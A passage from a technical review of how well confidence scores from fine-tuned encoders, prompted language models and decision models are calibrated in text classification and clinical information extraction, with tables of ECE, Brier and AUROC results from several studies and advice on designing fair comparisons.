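Some encoders score each candidate phrase as a whole, so they don't need a combining rule, but their scores can still be poorly calibrated. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, tested three sizes of GLiNER, an encoder that can look for new entity types without further training. Its scores were overconfident on news, social media posts and long articles, with an ECE of 0.24 to 0.47. Chaganti didn't fine-tune GLiNER for these texts, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers trained for a specific task.

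A study of two other phrase-scoring encoders, *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026), reports ECE values below 0.001. But the models scored about 3.6 million candidates in each test set, and nearly all of these were non-entities. The two models gave the real entities average probabilities of only 0.38 and 0.57. At a threshold of 0.5, the first model would have missed about 60% of the real entities.

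### What studies of encoders have found

Guo and colleagues write that small neural networks were usually well calibrated in 2005, but the modern networks they tested in 2017 were not. On images from 100 classes, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident.

BERT and its successor RoBERTa first looked like exceptions. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both on three language tasks, none of them extraction. They then tested each model on text from the same source as its training data and from a different source:

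| Task | BERT's ECE, same → different source | RoBERTa's ECE, same → different source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.025 → 0.070 | 0.019 → 0.036 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.027 → 0.085 | 0.023 → 0.096 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.025 → 0.126 | 0.018 → 0.119 |

The best temperatures were between 0.99 and 1.39 in-domain, so the models needed little correction there, and between 1.25 and 3.61 out-of-domain. Confidence still fell out-of-domain when the task became harder. On the third task, BERT's accuracy dropped from 79% in-domain to 34% out-of-domain. Its out-of-domain ECE was 0.126, so its average confidence there can't have been above 47%.

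Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, with a target probability of 0.9 for the correct label. The loss is then lowest at 0.9, so training no longer pushes the probability toward 1. On the third task, label smoothing lowered RoBERTa's out-of-domain ECE from 0.119 to 0.021 but raised its in-domain ECE from 0.018 to 0.088. Developers therefore can't count on one training setting to suit both familiar and unfamiliar text.

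Kong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about BERT in the same year. On the 15 newsgroup topics it had trained on, BERT was more accurate than a small convolutional network (87.4% compared with 83.9%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5% compared with 4.0%. If all of BERT's calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 97%.

The two studies can both be right. Kong and colleagues blame large models overfitting small sets of labels, and 20 Newsgroups has only about 20,000 messages, while Desai and Durrett's first task has more than half a million training sentence pairs. A hospital with 1,000 labelled notes is closer to Kong and colleagues' situation. Task difficulty also matters. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a newer encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, had an ECE of 0.013 on a dataset where it was 98% accurate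 and 0.141 on one where it was 71% accurate.

#### Matching records

Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, report some of the lowest ECE values for a fine-tuned model. Despite the title, they tested only RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, which had to decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as a product or a song.

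The ECE values look excellent, but most pairs were easy to reject because 72% to 89% were not matches. A useful comparison is a model that makes the same decisions but gives every pair a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Its ECE would equal its error rate. The last column estimates that rate from the F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of false matches and missed matches:

| Records | F1 | ECE | ECE with only 0 and 1 |
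|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 90.8 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Citations | 98.8 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Songs | 90.5 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Companies | 82.8 | 0.055 | 0.086 |

For products and citations, RoBERTa's probabilities were hardly better calibrated than if it had given every prediction 100% confidence. Its ECE was low because its accuracy was high. Kamsteeg and colleagues call the overconfidence slight, which is true of the average over all pairs, but the probabilities were little help in identifying the remaining errors. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by at most 24%.

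#### Mental-health posts

Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, fine-tuned twelve encoders to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. The encoders came from four families, including one trained on clinical notes. All twelve were overconfident even on in-domain data, and the temperatures that best corrected this ranged from 1.32 to 1.52. After temperature scaling, each had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011 or less.

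They then tested four of the encoders, and two combinations of encoders, on a separate set of Reddit posts. The temperatures fitted on these posts ranged from 1.37 to 2.40. All were above 1, which again indicates overconfidence. Before this correction, the ECE ranged from 0.053 to 0.105. Refitting the temperature on 892 of the new posts halved the ECE of the main three-encoder combination, from 0.066 to 0.033.

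The same combination was underconfident on in-domain data, even though Boulila and colleagues had calibrated each encoder separately before averaging the probabilities. Averaging lowers the top probability when the encoders disagree, and the combined answer was right more often than that lower probability indicated. A developer who combines several classifiers therefore needs to recalibrate the combined probabilities.

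The study's labels mostly reflect the forum where a post appeared, not a diagnosis. A calibrated score of 0.9 for "depression" means that about 90% of posts with that score have that label, but it doesn't measure how many of their writers have depression.

### Fine-tuned generative models

Developers can also fine-tune a generative model on labelled extractions. This training usually applies the same cross-entropy loss to each token of the correct output, so it can produce the same overconfidence.

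Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that the effect of fine-tuning on confidence depends partly on what the model could already do. They tested which questions Llama3-8B could answer, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of questions it could and couldn't answer. When it trained on questions it could already answer, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. When it trained on questions it couldn't answer, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better.

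Removing a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead kept all the questions and penalized high confidence only on the familiar ones. This lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

The tests covered only question answering, but the problem could easily be worse in extraction. A general model can already find most drug names in a note, so much of a hospital's training data would be familiar to it.

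Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small generative model, to extract entities, using about 1,000 sentences from company filings. On other filings, the model was severely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36 when confidence was based on each entity's token probabilities. A version three times as large, which they trained only once, still had an ECE of 0.32. Agreement across five runs of the smaller model had an ECE of only 0.12 on the same filings, but it was worse than token probabilities at separating right entities from wrong ones.

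## Direct comparisons of language models and fine-tuned classifiers

Few studies have measured the calibration of language models and fine-tuned classifiers on the same texts. In April 2023, Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT was much worse calibrated than BERT on all seven extraction tasks they tested. A more careful comparison, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, November 2026), found instead that fine-tuned encoders had larger calibration errors than language models built to choose among fixed options, although recalibration removed the difference on familiar data.

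### ChatGPT and BERT in 2023

Li and colleagues compared ChatGPT with BERT and RoBERTa, but measured ChatGPT's confidence differently from that of the other two models. BERT and RoBERTa learned each task from labelled examples, and their probabilities served as confidence. ChatGPT received a description of the task, the permitted labels and the text, but no examples, and had to state its confidence as a number up to 100. In the sample prompt for event detection, it also had to list its three and five most likely labels, give a reason for its answer, and judge whether that reason was sound.

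The study measured calibration on one dataset per task, using 50 equal-width bins. Entity typing means choosing a type for an entity that is already marked. Event detection means finding the word that signals an event, such as "attacked", and event arguments are the people and things involved. For the two tasks that combine several steps, relation extraction and event extraction, the F1 column covers only the last step:

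| Task | F1, BERT | F1, ChatGPT | ECE, BERT | ECE, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity typing | 80.3 | 85.6 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| Entity recognition | 92.8 | 67.2 | 0.052 | 0.204 |
| Relation classification | 89.1 | 42.5 | 0.023 | 0.460 |
| Relation extraction | 63.7 | 4.5 | 0.020 | 0.745 |
| Event detection | 71.8 | 17.1 | 0.161 | 0.656 |
| Event arguments | 65.3 | 28.9 | 0.154 | 0.699 |
| Event extraction | 51.0 | 7.3 | 0.211 | 0.699 |

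ChatGPT's expected calibration error was about four times BERT's for entity recognition and 20 times for relation classification. RoBERTa's results were similar to BERT's. ChatGPT was well calibrated only on entity typing, which was also the only task where its F1 was higher than BERT's.

#### Confidence on wrong answers

It would be natural to conclude that ChatGPT gave its wrong answers higher confidence than BERT did. In five of the seven tasks, the opposite was true:

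| Task | BERT, right / wrong | Difference | ChatGPT, right / wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity typing | 0.971 / 0.904 | 0.067 | 0.888 / 0.828 | 0.060 |
| Entity recognition | 0.990 / 0.866 | 0.124 | 0.864 / 0.785 | 0.079 |
| Relation classification | 0.983 / 0.871 | 0.112 | 0.868 / 0.839 | 0.029 |
| Relation extraction | 0.995 / 0.883 | 0.112 | 0.760 / 0.764 | −0.004 |
| Event detection | 0.882 / 0.770 | 0.112 | 0.852 / 0.737 | 0.115 |
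| Event arguments | 0.762 / 0.525 | 0.237 | 0.956 / 0.910 | 0.046 |
| Event extraction | 0.763 / 0.612 | 0.151 | 0.845 / 0.764 | 0.081 |

Much of ChatGPT's larger calibration error came from being wrong more often. With F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, ChatGPT's average confidence in relation classification was about 0.85, which was 43 percentage points above its accuracy. If BERT had been right only as often as ChatGPT, with its confidence on right and wrong answers unchanged, it would have been overconfident by 49 points. If ChatGPT had been right as often as BERT, it would have been underconfident by about 3 points. For entity recognition, BERT with ChatGPT's accuracy would have been overconfident by 28 points, compared with 17 for ChatGPT.

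A well-calibrated system is less confident on tasks that it does badly, but ChatGPT's average confidence stayed between about 0.76 and 0.92 on all seven tasks, while its F1 ranged from 4.5 to 85.6. Its average confidence was highest for event arguments, where its F1 was only 28.9. BERT's average confidence followed the difficulty of the task much more closely, falling from about 0.98 for entity recognition to 0.68 for event arguments.

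BERT's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on most tasks. The difference between its average confidence on right and wrong answers was larger than ChatGPT's in six of the seven tasks and nearly the same in event detection. In relation extraction, ChatGPT was slightly more confident when it was wrong, so Li and colleagues' suggestion to check its answers carefully when its confidence is relatively low would have helped little there. The difference in averages is only a rough guide to how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, because a small difference can still separate them well if the scores vary little. The study does not report AUROC.

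#### BERT scores that don't add up

Three of BERT's ECE values are too small to be consistent with the study's other figures. ECE can't be smaller than the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy on the same items. If BERT's F1 for entity typing were its accuracy, its average confidence would be about 0.96 and its accuracy 0.80, so its ECE would be at least 0.155, but the reported value is 0.012. Under the same assumption, its ECE would be at least 0.080 for relation classification and 0.317 for relation extraction, but the reported values are 0.023 and 0.020.

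F1 and ECE probably cover different sets of decisions, although the study doesn't say so. Correctly finding nothing raises accuracy but not F1. The reported confidence implies that BERT was right on at least 95% of the items used to calculate its ECE for entity typing and relation classification, and on at least 97% for relation extraction. Accuracy could be that high if the calculation for relation extraction included the many pairs of entities with no relation, or if the one for entity typing treated every possible type as a separate yes-or-no decision. Easy decisions like these can greatly reduce ECE, as in the multilingual entity study described earlier, where it was below 0.001.

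Another possibility is that the F1 scores came from different versions of BERT. Li and colleagues took some of their baseline results from published papers and reproduced others with public code.

ChatGPT's figures don't have this problem, since its ECE in all seven tasks is at least as large as its confidence and F1 imply. If BERT's values include easy decisions and ChatGPT's don't, the 20-fold difference in relation classification is exaggerated. BERT would probably still be better calibrated after a correction, because even an ECE of 0.08 or 0.10 would be far below ChatGPT's 0.460. The values for entity recognition are more trustworthy, because BERT's confidence and F1 imply a minimum ECE of about 0.053, almost exactly the reported 0.052.

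#### Unfamiliar labelling rules

ChatGPT's overconfidence also depended on what counted as correct. BERT learned each dataset's labelling rules from thousands of examples, while ChatGPT saw only the names of the labels. In a second test, Li and colleagues let ChatGPT answer without a list of labels and had three experts judge whether its answers were reasonable. On samples of a few hundred items, these were the results:

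| Task | Matched the reference, with label list | Reasonable to experts, without label list |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 69.0% | 93.3% |
| Relation classification | 43.3% | 84.3% |
| Event arguments | 17.3% | 65.3% |
| Event extraction | 4.9% | 28.8% |

An average confidence of 0.85 for relations would look about right by the experts' standard. This suggests that some of the measured overconfidence came from unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT was well calibrated, because the two columns describe different answers and "reasonable" is a lenient test. A hospital that needs its data to follow particular rules would still have to count answers that break them as errors, but it could also put the rules in the prompt.

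The ChatGPT of early 2023 is several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. Comparisons of ECE values still need care, because they can mix together differences in accuracy, in the kind of confidence measured and in the items scored.

### PubMedBERT and prompted biomedical models

Rasmussen and Qin included a fine-tuned encoder, PubMedBERT, in their study of how scoring rules affect calibration. PubMedBERT has 110 million parameters and was trained on biomedical articles. It sorted sentences from medical abstracts into the same five classes as the prompted models, with an accuracy of 82.7% and an ECE of 0.072. The two main prompted models had accuracies of 63% to 71%, and most of their ECE values were higher than PubMedBERT's.

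There were exceptions. With summed scoring, BioMistral had an ECE of 0.063 in one of its six runs. With mean-token scoring, Mistral-7B-Instruct had ECEs of 0.022 to 0.041 in three of its six runs. The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of the two prompted models, so it can also determine whether either looks better calibrated than the encoder.

Rasmussen and Qin say that PubMedBERT's row is not directly comparable with the others. They tested PubMedBERT on a separate sample with 400 sentences from each class, but tested the prompted models on classes at their natural frequencies, where the most common class made up about a third of the sentences. The mix of test items can change ECE by itself. PubMedBERT was also trained on about 176,000 labelled sentences, while each prompt contained only five examples.

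PubMedBERT's clearest advantage was accuracy. This partly explains why its multiclass Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all five labels, was lower than that of the best prompted run (0.254 versus 0.440).

*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) supports the usual claim more directly. It tested systems that assign several topics to each article in RCV1, a collection of Reuters news stories. The prompted models received similar labelled articles as examples. Fine-tuned models were more accurate and better calibrated on both common and rare topics, and ran up to 10,000 times faster. BERT-based classifiers had the best calibration. Topic labelling is closer to document classification than to finding entities or relations, but like clinical coding, it involves many labels, some of them rare.

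### Decision models

In September and October 2026, several companies released decision models. These models take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. For the heart attack in the clinical note, the options could be the six assertion statuses, and the model might return 0.93 for "not associated with the patient" and a total of 0.07 for the other five. Developers thus get the kind of output a classifier provides without training a model on the task.

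*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these products, made by the company TypeSafe AI. Jev can choose among up to 255 options, answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, or place a text on a scale. It suits fields with fixed values. Using it to find every drug in a note is harder, because another program would first have to list the candidate phrases.

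On 37 public datasets, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it chose among options, but less reliable for yes-or-no questions. In detecting attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions, Jev ranked texts very well, with an AUROC of 0.982, but a threshold of 0.5 caught only half of the attempts. It raised no false alarms at that threshold, so a lower one would have caught more. On unfair terms in online contracts, choosing thresholds on labelled examples raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. A hospital that asks "Does this patient smoke?" should therefore not assume that 0.5 is the right threshold.

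The study compared Jev with two prompted open-weight models, not with fine-tuned classifiers. It used the probabilities that the prompted models assigned to short answer codes, such as A and B. For the typical question, these codes had at least 99.7% of the probability before renormalization, so forcing a choice among them discarded almost none of it.

#### Ten emotion datasets

Piccolo and colleagues compared decision models with fine-tuned encoders directly. They used ten datasets of social-media posts and comments in five languages, with 12,633 test texts in total. Every text expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear, and the systems had to choose one of the four. The study tested three decision models:

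- Jev.
- OpenAI Decisions, which runs on GPT-6 Luna.
- Strands Decider 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters.

The two encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, had already been trained on other data to recognize emotions. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder three times on each dataset separately and tested every version on all the datasets. Here, "out-of-domain" means any dataset other than the one a version was fine-tuned on. For XLM-EMO, they excluded two datasets that overlapped with its original training data.

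They also tried label scoring with two ordinary prompted models from the Qwen family. Recalibration was by temperature scaling:

| System | ECE as returned | ECE recalibrated | Multiclass Brier as returned | Multiclass Brier recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
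| tabularisai, in-domain | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
| XLM-EMO, in-domain | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| tabularisai, out-of-domain | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
| XLM-EMO, out-of-domain | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, label scoring | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, label scoring | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.301 |

Before recalibration, all three decision models had a lower ECE than either encoder, even in-domain, and the 95% confidence intervals for these differences excluded zero. The study found that the encoders were more accurate in-domain, which roughly offset their worse calibration in the Brier score. Lower accuracy therefore can't explain the encoders' larger calibration errors, although it did explain ChatGPT's in 2023.

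The encoders were overconfident. The temperature that best corrected them averaged 2.8, which lowered a confidence of 0.98 to 0.80 in the earlier two-label example. Jev and OpenAI Decisions needed only about 1.4, and Strands Decider 2B needed 0.8 because it was slightly underconfident. Piccolo and colleagues had given rare emotions extra weight during fine-tuning, which can distort probabilities, but removing the effect of those weights did not change calibration.

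Overfitting is a more likely cause. Nine of the ten training sets had only about 1,300 to 4,300 texts, and training ran for up to 20 passes through the data. The researchers kept the version with the best F1 on separate validation texts, but that version can still be overconfident. The study did not test this explanation.

#### After recalibration

Recalibration lowered the encoders' in-domain ECE to about 0.05, close to the decision models' 0.037 to 0.047, and none of the remaining differences in ECE was distinguishable from zero. Strands Decider 2B then had a significantly worse Brier score than both encoders. A hospital with enough labels to fine-tune an encoder can usually spare some for recalibration, so the results after recalibration matter more when choosing between an encoder and a decision model.

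The decision models kept a small advantage out-of-domain in five of six comparisons. That test helped the encoders because it recalibrated them with labels from the new dataset, fitting the temperature on half of each test set and applying it to the other half. With temperatures from their original datasets, XLM-EMO had an out-of-domain ECE of 0.101 and tabularisai had one of 0.120, both higher than the decision models' values with no correction.

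A hospital that borrows a classifier from another hospital and has no labels of its own is in a similar position, and the study gives it some reason to prefer a decision model. The encoders also lost a lot of accuracy when applied to another dataset. The macro-F1 of tabularisai (its average F1 over the four emotions) fell from 0.717 to 0.553, while the best decision models scored about 0.71 without training on any of the datasets.

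The Qwen results suggest that good calibration on this task doesn't require a special decision model. Qwen3.5-4B with label scoring had the lowest ECE before recalibration, at 0.074. Even Qwen3.5-2B had a lower ECE than the in-domain encoders, although it was much less accurate, with a macro-F1 of about 0.57. Its Brier score was also poor, at 0.403, so a low ECE alone isn't a good reason to choose a system.

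#### From emotions to extraction

Piccolo and colleagues tested the systems on classifying texts by four emotions, not on extraction. They removed texts with more than one of the emotions, and every remaining text had exactly one right answer among the options. The systems never had to find a phrase in a text, leave a field blank or decide how many items to return. The results are most relevant to fields with a few fixed values, such as assertion status.

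The study also doesn't show how well calibrated GPT-6 Luna is when it writes its answer. In that mode, the model returned only the name of an emotion, without probabilities, and the prompt did not ask it to state its confidence. The ECE of 0.090 is for OpenAI Decisions, a different product that uses the same underlying model. OpenAI does not document how that product calculates its probabilities, so they may already include some recalibration, and the same is true of Jev.

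The decision models' training data may also have included some of these public datasets. Piccolo and colleagues chose which calibration differences to test after seeing the average results but before calculating any confidence intervals.

The averages hide large differences in accuracy between datasets. On German Reddit posts, the best systems without fine-tuning beat the in-domain encoders by 13 to 16 points of macro-F1. On GoEmotions, the largest dataset, they scored 17 to 22 points lower than the encoders. One reason may be that GoEmotions groups many positive feelings under "joy", a rule that a system can learn only from examples or instructions. Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 joyful test texts as anger, while the fine-tuned tabularisai did so for 126. As with ChatGPT in 2023, a model can be confidently wrong because it hasn't learned how the annotators used a label.

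### Predictions from patient records

Another comparison often comes up in discussions of language models in medicine, but it involves neither extraction nor BERT. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a conventional machine-learning method, trained on local hospital records. The systems had to predict whether a patient would leave hospital within 24 hours, or whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The language models received each patient's data as a list of fields and stated a probability:

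| System | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| Trained trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

Both measures here concern whether patients had the outcome, not whether an extracted item was correct. The trained tree-based models scored much better than GPT-4 on both. GPT-4's Brier score for discharge was no better than the score from giving every patient a probability of 0.5.

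The Brier score can be misleading when an outcome is rare, as the intensive care results show. GPT-3.5 scored almost as well as the trees and far better than GPT-4, yet it was barely better than chance at distinguishing patients who went to intensive care from those who did not. A model that distinguishes patients this poorly can score 0.060 only if few of them went to intensive care, probably about 6% or fewer, and if it gave most patients a low probability. Brown and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but their calibration curves are better evidence of it, and these also favoured the trees.

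Including up to five similar patients in the prompt improved GPT-4's Brier score for intensive care from 0.219 to 0.152 but made GPT-3.5's scores worse on both tasks. The study didn't recalibrate the language models. Recalibration might have narrowed the gap in Brier scores, as it did in the later study by Bigan and Dufour, but it would not have fixed the models' weak ranking of patients.

Like Bigan and Dufour's results, these results don't carry over to extraction, because the models had to predict an answer that isn't in the record. The trees had also learned from local patients how often each outcome happens. The older models in this study could have predicted discharge poorly and still copied drug names well.

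### What a fair comparison must hold constant

None of the three main studies in this section compared the two kinds of system on extraction with everything else equal:

| Condition | Li and colleagues | Rasmussen and Qin | Piccolo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from text | yes | no | no |
| Same test texts | yes | no | yes |
| Same decisions scored | unclear | yes | yes |
| Language model's confidence | stated | label scoring | option probabilities |
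| Both kinds recalibrated | no | no | yes |
| Classifier tested out-of-domain | no | no | yes |

A better test would score both systems on the same items where possible. For assertion status, evaluators can give both systems the same marked problems from the same notes and score one decision per problem. For entity extraction, the items will differ because each system returns its own list. Evaluators should then score only the returned entities for both systems, use one matching rule, and report recall alongside calibration.

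Both systems also need the same information about the task. If the classifier learns from 500 labelled notes, the prompted model should get the annotation guidelines and be able to use the same 500 notes, either as examples in the prompt or to choose between prompts. Evaluators should then recalibrate both systems on a second set of notes and test them on a third. They should keep the results from before and after recalibration separate, since a hospital without labelled notes can use only the original scores.

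The source of confidence is harder to match across systems, and many studies can't compare confidence at all. In Chaganti's test of entity recognition, for example, the GLiNER encoders provided confidence scores but the generative systems did not. When a study compares a classifier's probabilities with a prompted model's stated confidence, any difference could come from the type of model, the type of confidence, or both. Researchers could isolate the effect of fine-tuning by using label scoring on one open-weight model before and after fine-tuning it on the task, with the same prompt and scoring rule. If the goal is to help a hospital choose a product, they should instead test the best confidence score that each system offers.

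Two systems will almost never be equally accurate, but evaluators can limit the effect of accuracy on the comparison by looking separately at items where both gave the same answer. Suppose a classifier and a prompted model label 1,000 problems and agree on 800, and 760 of those shared answers are correct. Both systems are then right on 95% of those items. If the classifier's average confidence on them is 0.99 and the prompted model's is 0.96, the classifier is overconfident by four percentage points and the prompted model by one, and accuracy can't explain the difference.

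The 800 items on which the two systems agree will mostly be easy, so the 200 on which they disagree need their own analysis. At most one system can be right on each disputed item, so their accuracies on these items add up to no more than 100%. If both systems have an average confidence above 50% on these items, at least one of them is overconfident.

Evaluators should run the whole test on notes from the hospital that supplied the classifier's training data, and again on notes from another hospital. They should keep the prompt, recalibration rule and threshold from the first hospital, because a prompted model, like a classifier, can depend on choices that developers made using local notes. The second hospital most needs to know how many correct values it could accept from each system without review at the same error rate, such as 5%. That number reflects accuracy, ranking and missed items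 together, while ECE and the signed gap measure how well the confidence scores match actual accuracy.

The test also has to be large enough. In the emotion study, the 95% intervals for in-domain differences in ECE were still about 0.02 to 0.03 wide with more than 12,000 texts. A hospital that tests two systems on 300 items would get much wider intervals and could easily miss a difference as large as the one between the decision models and the encoders. The hospital would make the best use of its labels by comparing the systems on the same notes and resampling whole notes when calculating the intervals.

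## What evaluations on clinical text have found

Language models have been overconfident on some clinical texts and underconfident on others. Shrestha and Kim found that GPT-4.1 was overconfident about entities from radiology reports but, by their account, slightly underconfident about most entities from drug labels. Other researchers have found excellent calibration on synthetic notes and clear underconfidence after fine-tuning. The results depend on the text, the model, and how strictly evaluators judge the answers.

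### Why clinical text is hard for confidence

A single short word can reverse the meaning of a clinical finding. In "No fever, cough or chest pain, but feels dizzy", "no" applies to the first three symptoms but not the fourth. A model can copy all four with token probabilities close to 1 and still give one of them the wrong status. A missing negation can also reverse the meaning. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* identified seven reports in its test set that doctors had later corrected. In one, the error was a missing negation, which neither a BERT classifier nor Llama 3.3 detected.

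Hedging in clinical text makes even the right answer uncertain. When radiologists write "cannot exclude" or "possibly representing", annotators have to decide whether the finding counts as present, uncertain or absent. Experts also don't always agree with themselves. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), an oncologist answered 1,927 questions about breast cancer records twice, at least two months apart, and gave the same answer 87.4% of the time. A well-calibrated model should be much less than certain on questions like the other 12.6%.

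Notes also contain facts about other people and other times, such as the father's heart attack in the earlier example. Doctors often copy text from old notes into new ones, so an outdated blood pressure can appear beside the current one. A model may extract the old value with high confidence and return it in every repeated run. Other facts are implied but not stated. For example, a patient who takes insulin probably has diabetes.

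Silence is harder still, because many forms offer only "yes" and "no" for a symptom that the note never mentions.

### Drug labels and radiology reports

Shrestha and Kim ran the most detailed test of confidence in clinical extraction. In both experiments, they measured confidence in an entity as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

For the first experiment, GPT-4.1 extracted entities such as drugs and side effects from 1,000 official US drug labels. A second model, GPT-5-mini, compared each entity with the label and gave it a score from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as correct. Of the 110,664 entities with both a score and a confidence value, 97.7% were correct. Shrestha and Kim then looked for a confidence threshold that would keep errors among the accepted entities to 5%:

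| Section of the label | Entities | ECE | Rejected | Accepted entities that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0.012 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0.018 | 0% | 97.9% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 0.055 | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 0.041 | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Paediatric use | 1,954 | 0.214 | 100% | none accepted |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
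| Geriatric use | 468 | 0.007 | 0% | 100% |

Shrestha and Kim describe GPT-4.1 as underconfident in most sections. The clear exception was the paediatric use section, where only 74.3% of entities were correct and the model was badly overconfident. A hospital that looked only at the overall accuracy of 97.7% would have missed this, because two easy sections supplied 89% of the entities.

For the second experiment, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted body parts and findings from 100 chest X-ray reports, with five worked examples in the prompt. An entity counted as correct only if its text and its label both matched the physicians' annotations exactly. Both models were overconfident. The table estimates their average confidence by adding ECE to precision, which is valid if the errors were all in the direction of overconfidence:

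| Entities | GPT-4.1: precision | ECE | Average confidence | Llama 4: precision | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 0.834 | 0.128 | 0.96 | 0.865 | 0.085 | 0.95 |
| Findings present | 0.827 | 0.140 | 0.97 | 0.905 | 0.064 | 0.97 |
| Findings absent | 0.833 | 0.102 | 0.94 | 0.902 | 0.051 | 0.95 |
| Findings uncertain | 0.305 | 0.525 | 0.83 | 0.444 | 0.396 | 0.84 |
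| All | 0.798 | 0.147 | 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.085 | 0.95 |

The two models had about the same average confidence, so Llama 4 Maverick's lower ECE came almost entirely from its higher precision.

Uncertain findings were by far the worst category. Confidence fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points on them, but precision fell by 40 to 50. GPT-4.1 also overused the label, as its precision and recall imply that it marked about 187 findings as uncertain, while the physicians marked 88.

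#### What the thresholds achieved

With a single threshold and a target error rate of 10%, Shrestha and Kim's method rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's entities and 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's. Precision among the accepted test entities was 0.876 for GPT-4.1 and 0.870 for Llama 4 Maverick, so both missed the target. With a separate threshold for each category, the method rejected every uncertain finding from both models. At a target of 5%, it rejected every entity.

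Shrestha and Kim present the target as a guarantee, but their rule leaves out the correction that conformal methods need for a limited calibration set. They also split the data by entity instead of by report, so entities from the same report could fall in both halves. The error rate could therefore be higher on new reports than it was in the test.

The thresholds also raised precision only slightly for Llama 4 Maverick. Accepting nearly all its test entities gave a precision of 0.849, and dropping about 18% of them raised it to 0.870. Shrestha and Kim say that the model needed less filtering than GPT-4.1 because its confidence scores better separated correct entities from incorrect ones. Its lower error rate before filtering, about 15% compared with 20%, explains at least part of the difference.

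#### Did the type of text reverse the direction?

Shrestha and Kim conclude that the direction of miscalibration depends on the domain. They suggest that drug labels are easy because they follow a standard format, while radiology reports are terse and full of hedges. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the text, because they also judged correctness differently for the two kinds of text.

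On the drug labels, GPT-5-mini judged an entity correct if the text supported it. On the radiology reports, an entity had to match the physicians' annotation exactly, so "small effusion" would count as an error if they had marked only "effusion". A looser rule would have made the models look less overconfident on the radiology reports, and exact matching could have made GPT-4.1 look overconfident on the labels. GPT-5-mini also comes from the same company as GPT-4.1 and may share some of its mistakes.

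Exact matching would explain all of GPT-4.1's overconfidence on the radiology reports only if a more lenient judge accepted nearly three quarters of the entities that failed it. That is possible, since experts in the 2023 ChatGPT study accepted far more answers than matched the reference, but nobody has tested it on these reports.

The evidence for underconfidence on the labels is also weaker than it looks. Shrestha and Kim base it on curves that plot accuracy at each level of confidence, and such curves can make a level with few entities look as important as one with thousands. Over all sections, ECE was 0.018, so GPT-4.1's average confidence was within 1.8 points of its 97.7% accuracy. It could have been slightly underconfident or slightly overconfident on average.

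Confidence scores were too high for some groups of entities from the drug labels. In the drug interactions section, all the accepted entities had confidence scores above 0.9999, but 5.2% of them were wrong.

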